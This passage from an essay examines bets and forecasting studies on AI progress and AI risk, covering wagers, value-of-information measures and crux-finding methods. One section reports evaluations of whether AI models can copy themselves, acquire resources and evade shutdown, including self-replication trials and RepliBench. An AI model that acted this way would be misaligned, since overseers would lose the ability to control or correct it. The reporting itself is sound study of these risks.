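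The two men will choose the judges together, and the judges will have broad discretion. They will decide what was technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, whether or not anyone has done it. This helps Brundage with obituaries, because no company has much reason to stage a formal test of them. It helps him less with a Pulitzer-calibre novel, because it is hard to see how anyone could show that AI can write one without having it do so. For the mathematical task, Willison (2026) notes that in August OpenAI published checkable versions of its solutions to ten open problems. However, those were the model's own proofs, and the bet asks for proofs from published papers.

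### The forecasters who changed sides

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was only three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven events:

- AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.
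- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.
- AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad, under Christiano's criteria.
- A company trains a single model on about $1 billion worth of computing.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed.
- Tesla's cars drive themselves 100,000 miles per major mistake.

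They offered to bet that no more than one of these would happen, either by the start of 2026 at even odds or by 2030 at 3:1 in their favour. Two people accepted.

Commenters objected that the offer did not contradict the post. To accept the 2030 version, someone had to be at least 75% sure that two or more of the events would happen, while the post had given only about a 30% chance to a much more extreme outcome. Matthew Barnett replied that the events fell so far short of AGI that anyone who feared imminent AGI should think them much more likely than that. But the odds also committed him and Tamay Besiroglu to very little, since they could have offered the 2030 bet while giving two or more events a 70% chance.

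Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose. He conceded the following March, and Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, two years before the earlier deadline. Both were right to concede, because OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH in 2024 and the olympiad gold came in July 2025. In his retrospective, Barnett called the bet a bad one even for people who expect AGI late, because scores had been rising quickly and random guessing already earns 25% on MMLU. He was surprised that more people had not bet against him.

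Barnett therefore learned something about benchmarks from losing, but not necessarily about AGI. He had written in 2022 that there was a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and transforming the economy. The two men's later bets are better evidence that they had become more optimistic about AI. Each bet on AI progress against a more sceptical professor, Barnett in January 2023 and Besiroglu in March 2025.

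### An economist's exams

Barnett's new opponent was Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and he expected the same of AI. He bet $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan marks the exams himself. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an earlier one.

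Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. At first he suspected that the model had seen his blog post with the answers, though friends assured him that it had no new training data. He tested this suspicion with an exam from a completely new course, and GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he dropped the suspicion, compared himself to doubting Thomas and declared that this was "the real deal".

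Caplan had expected AI to get an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, the AI's chance of getting the five or more As in six needed to win would be 7/64, or 11%. After GPT-4's first A, he put his own chance of winning at only 10–15%, which gives the AI 85–90%. Moving from 11% to 85–90% implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 45 to 75. This is far larger than the ratio of 2 that Christiano had promised for the olympiad, although Caplan was revising a much narrower claim.

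Caplan changed his mind almost at once, but he still refused to concede the bet. He explained that he might win by luck and that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay, since Barnett had paid his $500 in advance. Barnett wasn't sure he had won either. When he marked GPT-4's answers himself, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he also gave them an A, but not by a wide enough margin to be confident about five exams out of six.

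### Pictures, theorems and a crash

Scott Alexander's bet on image generators shows that the eventual winner of a bet can declare victory too early. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to combine the parts of a complicated scene by June 2025. A model would get ten attempts at each of five prompts, one of which asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. To pass, it had to get every detail right at least once on three of the five. Alexander claimed victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, in which he had substituted robots for people because Imagen did not produce images of people. Alexander (2025) recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that his claim failed an independent evaluation, and that two newer generators also fell short in January 2024. ChatGPT later passed in time for the deadline.

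Alexander then argued that the result counts against dismissing AI as a "stochastic parrot" that imitates without understanding, because deep enough pattern-matching is understanding. His opponent could accept that the pictures won the bet and still reject that argument, since the bet did not define understanding. Marcus, who was not part of the bet, complained in the comments that Alexander had beaten an unknown opponent while some of Marcus's own image tests remained unsolved.

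In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by March 2030. They agreed that Litt would have the final say on who won. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, says the AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt risked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average.

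By February 2026, Litt expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said he had misjudged even the models that already existed, though this misjudgment showed more in the tone of his comments than in their content. He also described the standard as the "best few papers" of 2025, which sounds higher than that of a typical *Annals* paper. The two versions could have led to a dispute, but Litt conceded in August, after OpenAI announced its ten solutions. He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that no AI had yet met the condition but that he expected one to do so very soon.

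In that interview he said that, besides getting the date wrong, he had wrongly assumed that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Models were doing excellent work in a small part of mathematics but still lacked many human skills. Their enormous knowledge made up for some of those skills, and others turned out to be unnecessary. His concession is more convincing because he was the judge and could have held out until 2030 with little risk of being overruled.

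The bet on an AI market crash had more objective criteria, but they measured the wrong thing. In 2025 Remmelt and Marcus (a trader, not Gary Marcus) agreed that Remmelt would receive $25,000 if AI crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it did not. At least two of these had to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
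- Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt needed a 16.7% chance of winning to break even on average. He first estimated his chance at about 25%, which gave the bet an expected value of $2,500 for him. He later lowered his estimate to about 12.5%, which made the expected value minus $1,250, but said he would honour the bet. By early 2026 both AI companies had passed their thresholds for both years, so Remmelt could no longer win, and the trader asked to be paid.

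A crash late in 2026 would not have saved Remmelt's bet, because it could not have undone revenue the companies had already earned. He thought the most likely crash was one in which investment collapsed but customers mostly kept paying, and he expected it by 2029, not necessarily by 2026. He still thought a crash fairly likely after lowering his estimate, which is consistent because his own terms for the bet left out most of what he was predicting. He also wanted the bet as a hedge, since he planned to spend any winnings on organizing resistance to weakened AI companies. People who bet for that reason may accept worse odds than their beliefs justify.

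### Paying up without changing one's mind

The best-known scientific bet of this kind was on metal prices. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned of mass starvation in *The Population Bomb*, accepted the economist Julian Simon's offer to bet on whether population growth would make metals scarcer and so raise their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues notionally bought $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them the difference if the total value had risen by 1990, after inflation, and they would pay him if it had fallen. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

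Ehrlich did not change his view. He told the journalist John Tierney that the bet meant nothing, and compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says things are going fine as he passes the tenth floor. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 environmental and social trends. Simon declined because he thought many of them did not measure human welfare directly.

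Ehrlich had a better excuse for losing than he usually gets credit for. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated in 2010 that he would have won in about 61% of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Metal prices also depend on recessions and new mines, so one decade of prices is weak evidence about overpopulation. But that was also true in 1980, when he picked the metals and was eager to bet, and he probably would not have called the result meaningless if he had won.

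Others have changed their views a great deal after losing. Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of AI, had bet against a rapid rise in METR's time horizon and lost in 2026 because of Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not, and that he was moving to research that would produce results sooner. He added that the lost bet was not the main reason. Like Litt, he had expected to lose for some time, so his views had mostly changed before he paid.

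### Why many disagreements never become bets

A long bet ties up money unless the parties trust each other. One commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer pointed out that setting aside $3,000 until 2030 to win $1,000 would earn 33% in about eight years, or less than 4% a year. An index fund might do better without requiring any prediction. Besiroglu had proposed a series of two-year contracts to get round this. The parties to the growth bet chose to adjust the stakes for inflation and hold no money in escrow, so the bet depends on their honour and reputations. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out a bet that runs until 2044, with Caplan himself as judge. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in some year is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000.

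Small stakes avoid the problem of tied-up money but put little pressure on anyone. One person who accepted the 2022 offer said the amount would hardly affect his life over the next three years, and that he mainly wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously. The trader in the crash bet defended large stakes, saying they force people to be at least a little more serious. A commenter replied that what matters is the size of the stake relative to a person's means. For well-known people, the public record of having lost probably matters more than the money.

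A pessimist who wins a bet on catastrophe will not be able to collect. Caplan's solution, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is for the optimist to pay first. In 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This is close to an ordinary loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. Someone who discounts future money at 5% a year would break even with only about a 6% chance of doom, so Yudkowsky's acceptance is weak evidence of how worried he is. The bet also depends on the pessimist still being able to repay after 13 years of expecting the end. Caplan says nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn accepted one several years later.

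Many offers get no answer. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes one such offer. Marcus first offered to bet Musk $100,000. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched it, and other supporters brought the total to $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either bet or admit that his forecast was a hunch. Musk did not reply, but he had little reason to care about the money, so his silence does not show that he expected to lose. Forecasters on Metaculus have since given a 96% chance that AI will achieve at least three of Marcus's tasks before 2030, which suggests that Musk ignored a bet he would probably have won.

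Sceptics can also word an offer so cautiously that they lower their own chance of winning. In 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that AI would not transform the US economy by February 2029. Under the terms in *zeshen's shortform*, he wins only if every condition on a long list holds, including that no official category of occupations loses half its jobs. Ten independent conditions that are each 95% likely will all hold only about 60% of the time. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, thinks deBoer may have been rash to include the condition on occupations, because a single tiny category could lose half its jobs and decide the bet. Setting that risk aside, Kling gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning.

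Those who do bet are not typical experts. Many know each other from a few blogs and forums where betting is a point of honour. Caplan has written an oath promising to bet on his words, refine them or take them back when challenged. When Metaculus opened a series of questions on his bets, he had gone nearly two decades without losing one, though such a record depends partly on which bets a person accepts. The economist Tyler Cowen lost a bet to him on unemployment and then complained that betting turns a disagreement into a contest of status. A reader of Caplan (2016) thought the complaint would have been more convincing before the loss, but another noted that the bet was worth taking if Cowen had only a 9% chance of being right. Marcus's bet with Brundage has the same threshold, so losing it would not by itself show that Marcus had been overconfident.

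Caplan usually bets that things will stay roughly as they are. In 2023, two months before GPT-4 got its A, a reader warned him that someone who dismisses every new technology will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss each one that matters until it is obvious.

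## The search for questions that would move both sides on AI risk

Most bets on AI are about what machines will be able to do, and the results are little evidence of whether those machines will be dangerous. To bet usefully on danger, two opponents need a question that will be settled within a few years and whose answer would change what they expect to happen decades later. Christiano and Yudkowsky never found one, but larger groups have since searched using more quantitative methods.

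An older method for such searches is *double crux*, which the Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit, taught at its workshops. Duncan Sabien described it in a 2017 LessWrong post. Two people who disagree about a claim each list the beliefs behind their view that, if false, would change their mind. They then look for a belief that one of them holds and the other rejects. Suppose one person fears AI because she thinks safety tests will miss a deceptive AI system, and the other is unworried because he thinks the tests will catch it. They can then investigate the tests instead of arguing about AI risk as a whole. If they can't settle the question about the tests, they repeat the procedure on it.

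This method suits views that depend on one or two beliefs. Someone with ten separate reasons may have no single belief whose loss would overturn the conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of the method. Forecasters use a looser definition, in which a crux only has to shift a probability, so they can measure how good a crux is.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people in April and May 2023 to search for cruxes about AI and human survival. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the year before. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organizers expected each of them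 to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

Every participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or world output was below $1 trillion a year. The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and then proposed cruxes.

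Participants and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that would take ten minutes each to forecast and four that would take about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used conservation of expected evidence to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

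The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this slight convergence owes little to the arguments. The sceptics' mean fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), refers to the "limits" of such collaborations, while the original report's subtitle referred to their "potential and pitfalls".

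### How much a question is worth

The study scored each question by its *value of information* (VOI), which measures how far someone expects the answer to move their forecast. It uses the same bits of credit as Christiano's bet. If a person moves from probability p to probability q, and q is right, their average gain in bits is

D(q, p) = q × log2(q/p) + (1 − q) × log2((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Write U for the catastrophe, C for a yes on the crux, and P(U | C) for the probability of the catastrophe given a yes. Then

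VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which changes the units but not the comparisons. One question is whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. Yael's forecast of catastrophe was 22.9%, and would become 30.5% if the answer were yes and 19.4% if it were no. The VOI is 0.315 × 0.0221 + 0.685 × 0.0052, or about 0.0105 bits. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.776 bits to Yael, so this question provides about 1.4% of the maximum.

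A question has zero value of information (VOI) if neither answer would change the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance of a "yes" to a question about serious AI-assisted cyberattacks, but Eve's forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% either way.

A question that informs one person may still do nothing for an argument between two. The study therefore also calculated the *value of discrimination* (VOD), the amount by which an answer should reduce a disagreement. If two people's forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which is what each would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other is right. Then

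VOD = disagreement now − [c × disagreement after a yes + (1 − c) × disagreement after a no]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes (the geometric mean of their odds). The evaluation question did best on this measure. The table shows it for Yael and a sceptic called Blake, who were the median of the 121 possible pairs.

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points | Disagreement in bits |
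|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| They do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

Blake put the probability of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, so the compromise is 22.2%. Using that probability, the average disagreement once the answer is known is 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33 = 1.55 bits, about 5% less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, though averaging the gaps in points directly gives only about 1.0.

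### Why the best question closes so little

A yes would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected convergence comes from a no, which would bring them closer by reassuring Yael a little.

Even that convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. By conservation of expected evidence, Yael's forecasts after the two answers must average 22.9% when weighted by Yael's own probabilities. Blake's forecast barely moves, so the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. With Blake's probabilities it is about 20.9 points, because Blake thinks the reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does. By the same reasoning, if two people agree on how likely each answer to a crux is, they cannot expect the answer to bring their forecasts closer on average, however much it would move either of them.

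For an event to be a good crux, people must therefore disagree about whether it will happen but agree on what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Waiting until 2030 would settle over 99% of their disagreement, but only because their disagreement is all about what will happen by then.

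The answer to a single question would seldom settle a real disagreement. The median concerned participant saw a 25% chance of a yes on the evaluation question, and the median sceptic saw a 1% chance. But a yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk only to 1%, and a no would lower the median concerned participant's only to about 23%. Someone who expects the danger to come in the 2040s has little reason to relax after a quiet 2020s. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

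The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably already disagree less. Several questions together might settle more of it, but the study did not collect forecasts conditional on combinations of answers. Adding up the questions' separate values would exaggerate their combined effect, since an AI that can copy itself is also more likely to do well on other tests.

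### What each side wanted to know

The two groups' best questions were mostly different. The table gives the median value of some of them, as a percentage of what knowing the future for certain would be worth to the same person.

| What happens by about 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
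| Evaluators find self-copying, resource acquisition and evasion of shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such changes as a sign of important news, not as a reason to follow the crowd. But neither group trusted the other's experts to react sensibly to news. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers became less worried.

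On average, that question would push the sides apart. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and would keep it there either way. She also gave the researchers only a 1% chance of changing their minds, which makes the compromise probability low, so the result depends mostly on Riley's rise. Their disagreement would grow by about 10%.

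The other differences follow from each side's reasons. Many sceptics thought that killing everybody would be extremely hard, so they wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI causing real harm, such as swinging an election on its own initiative. The concerned group wanted to know whether researchers could control advanced AI. An agreed theoretical solution to that problem would lower their median estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

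Some popular indicators did badly. Whether US growth would average 4% a year until 2030 had no value to the median person on either side. Whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070 was the most valuable question to the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but people disagreed about what it would mean. Such growth would make ten of the 22 participants more worried and eight less worried, and four would not change. Those who would worry less thought it would show that people could control very capable AI. MacAskill's bet with Moll could therefore have a clear winner without bringing anyone closer to agreement about the danger.

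### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the groups disagreed. The first was that they had not listened to or understood each other, as critics of the earlier tournament had suspected. In the new study, sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and concerned participants 31, and at the end each side could list most of the other's main arguments. The report calls this "moderate evidence" against a misunderstanding in one passage and "strong evidence" in another.

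"Moderate" seems the right description. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Listing arguments is also a fairly easy test of understanding. The two groups' unequal hours make the comparison even harder to interpret, although the sceptics, who were supposedly unfamiliar with the case for worrying, did most of the extra work.

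The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They often did, but for the reasons already given, this accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The third hypothesis, that the two sides differed about the longer term, had more support. The study's questions covered a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

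| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| A bad outcome from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| A bad outcome from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No such outcome in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

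So the sceptics thought that powerful AI was coming and might well end badly, but much later. They expected machines to take a long time to master physical work and the last few mental tasks, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely. But the two groups agreed about the next thousand years partly because the definition was broad. Their medians for whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 were still 12% and 0.02%. Nobody has shown that they can forecast as far ahead as 3023, and many participants acknowledged this about their own long-range figures.

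The last explanation was that the groups reasoned differently about the future in general. One concerned participant pointed out that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for human extinction, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. With five independent steps that are each 50% likely, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The groups also started from different precedents, the sceptics from the world's usually slow pace of change and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

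These may not be general habits of thought. One commenter asked whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that the group has to rely on theory because it is predicting a break with precedent. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against an argument. That failure is some evidence, but the records mostly come from questions about the next two years, and the sceptics were chosen for their low forecasts of AI risk.

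No forecasting question could bring the two sides together if they wanted different things. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, tested whether they do by sorting arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to premises about causes, with moral values playing little part. One side thinks engineers can design complex systems to behave as intended, while the other expects behaviour that nobody planned. The paper could have missed some moral differences, because people speaking to a large audience may keep to arguments they expect listeners to accept. If the paper is right, evidence could in principle settle the dispute, but a general belief about complex systems is hard to turn into a question that can be answered by 2030.

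### How stable the answers were

The organizers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how far apart AI experts are in general. With eleven people on each side, chance could also account for much of the ranking of questions.

A bigger problem is that the answers changed when people had more time. Participants forecast the evaluation question twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. Participants also twice forecast the risk of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the disasters raised the concerned group's median forecast to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast without any disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to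 90%. Presumably some participants imagined that people had lost control of AI, and others that the disasters had scared people into acting.

This matters for any statement about what would change someone's mind. Two people can say that "an AI resists being shut down" would change their views by different amounts because one imagines a machine defying a government and the other a harmless quirk in a laboratory. If they both saw the same event, they might react similarly. Better wording reduces the problem, but the person answering still has to imagine the rest of the world in which the event happens.

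### Two of the questions by late 2026

One of the ten-minute questions already looks settled. The question was whether by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. To count, the key parts of the solution had to come from prompting an AI, and Claude's role, as Alpöge describes it, appears to meet that standard.

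The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. The median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. The median concerned participant's would be 20% if yes and about 24% if no. By these forecasts, the most famous AI result of 2026 should hardly have moved the sceptics and should have slightly reassured the concerned group. The forecasts were quick, and nobody had asked what a proof as early as 2026 would mean, but they don't fit well with Yudkowsky's claim that people had long named this proof as a warning sign.

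The evaluation question stays open until the end of 2030, but by the end of 2025 evaluators had already found parts of what it describes. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models had copied themselves in at least half of their trials, and concluded that AI had crossed a red line. The following April the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into smaller tasks. The best model could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but it had trouble passing identity checks and keeping its copies running. In August 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably could not survive and spread on its own. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what the best ones can do now.

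The Fudan result and METR's verdict also show how people could end up arguing over the question's answer. The verdict can come from METR or "a project with similar objectives", and the tests must closely resemble real conditions. If projects disagree, a panel will determine what most of them believe. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary complained that one criterion was much harder than the others for a model built to run on specialized hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

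Even an undisputed yes would not move everyone the same way. One sceptic said in advance that the abilities might be present "only barely" and that discovering them would lead people to improve their safeguards. A yes would also reassure some of the concerned participants, because it would show that evaluators can catch dangerous abilities in time.

### Getting better questions from interviews

The institute tried another approach in a 2024 study by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and helped them build *conditional trees*. Each participant starts from a distant outcome, such as human extinction from AI by 2100, and names an earlier event that would greatly change their forecast of it. They then suppose that this event has happened, or that it hasn't, and name a later event that would matter most in that case. Each branch is a possible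 history with its own probability of the outcome. This addresses a gap in the 2023 study by allowing the value of a later question to depend on the answers to earlier ones.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers to some of them would change their forecasts, and did the same for the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The questions from the interviews that would be answered by 2030 had, on average, nine times the value of information of the popular ones.

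That ratio is large, but the popular questions were a weak standard, and there were only eight raters. People may have written the popular questions because they were topical or easy to judge. The comparison still suggests that asking experts what would change their minds finds better questions than collecting the ones people like to forecast. It doesn't show that the questions would bring opponents closer to agreement, because each tree came from one person's view. As in the 2023 study, the values are based on what people said they would think later.

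### Whether forecasters can name their own cruxes

All these methods assume that people know what their forecasts depend on. This is hard to test on people because, unlike language models, they cannot make the same forecast thirty times from scratch. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree on. They then had the models make the forecasts repeatedly and looked for where the reasoning differed.

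For 59 college basketball games, a model predicted its cruxes after reading the same scouting reports it used for its forecasts. For one game, it predicted that a crux would be whether free throws were decisive, but its forecasts actually differed over such things as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The researchers pooled the predicted and actual cruxes and grouped those with the same meaning. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. For 15 questions about world events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

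The models did worse than this version of chance. This means that their predictions were about recognizably different things from their actual disagreements, not that the models were reliably wrong. Shuffling the labels produces two mixed lists drawn from the same pool, which naturally overlap a lot, while two lists on unrelated subjects would not overlap at all. Asking for more specific cruxes did not raise the overlap, and three other families of models showed the same pattern.

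The study counts every crux equally, so the models may have missed many trivial cruxes but caught the few that mattered. Its main models were also small. For the world events, the model that named the cruxes had not seen the web searches behind the forecasts, so it could hardly have foreseen disagreements over what they found.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave more credit for questions that mattered. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight models to name, for each, an event within the next 30 days that would help predict the answer. Once the event's outcome was known, they used the same D as in the VOI formula to compare the market's average price over the 24 hours before with its average over the 24 hours after. This measures how far a market actually moved instead of relying on what people say they would believe.

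The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Moments picked at random scored 0.007, because prices move all the time, and picking the largest move in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. Scores rose with model capability (a correlation of 0.90), so newer models would probably score higher.

Exact wording made a large difference here too. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek's model proposed asking whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted to the arrests. Similarly, an expert who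 promises to update on the formal announcement of a breakthrough may already have updated on earlier news.

The market's prices also fit conservation of expected evidence quite closely. Dai and colleagues looked at 2,088 events and found that, at every price level, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of what the earlier price implied. But other news may have arrived in the same two days, so they cannot be sure that a particular event caused a particular price move.

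Neither study shows how well people would do. In Reber and colleagues' study, a crux is something that varies between fresh attempts at the same forecast, whereas a person who names a crux means something that would change a view they have held for years. The models also forecast without any memory of the cruxes they had named, while people, like Lilley and Wheaton's participants, may try to stay consistent with what they promised. McDiarmid's psychologists roughly predicted their own updates, but only on results the researchers had picked for them, and choosing the right evidence in advance may be harder.

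In the 2023 collaboration, the median concerned participant said their forecast would fall only slightly if the US government adopted several proposed AI policies. Their forecast would be higher if polls showed that many Americans considered AI the country's most important problem than if polls did not, perhaps because something alarming would have to happen first. Yet within the same eight weeks, three people in that group became less worried because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

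## Joint experiments by scientific opponents outside AI

Most of the events in the AI risk study had not happened yet, so participants could only guess how they would react. Scientists who disagree about something measurable can test it themselves. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers with opposing views design a study together, say beforehand what each result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly.

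Without such an arrangement, each camp tends to run experiments it expects to support its own theory. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a survey of more than 400 experiments on consciousness, which found that an experiment's design was largely enough to predict which theory its results would support.

### Kahneman's rules

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) dates the first explicit example of adversarial collaboration to 1988. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained opposite results on whether people work harder for goals they helped to set. They designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and traced much of the difference to the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained why an assigned goal was reasonable, while Erez's had announced it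 without explanation.

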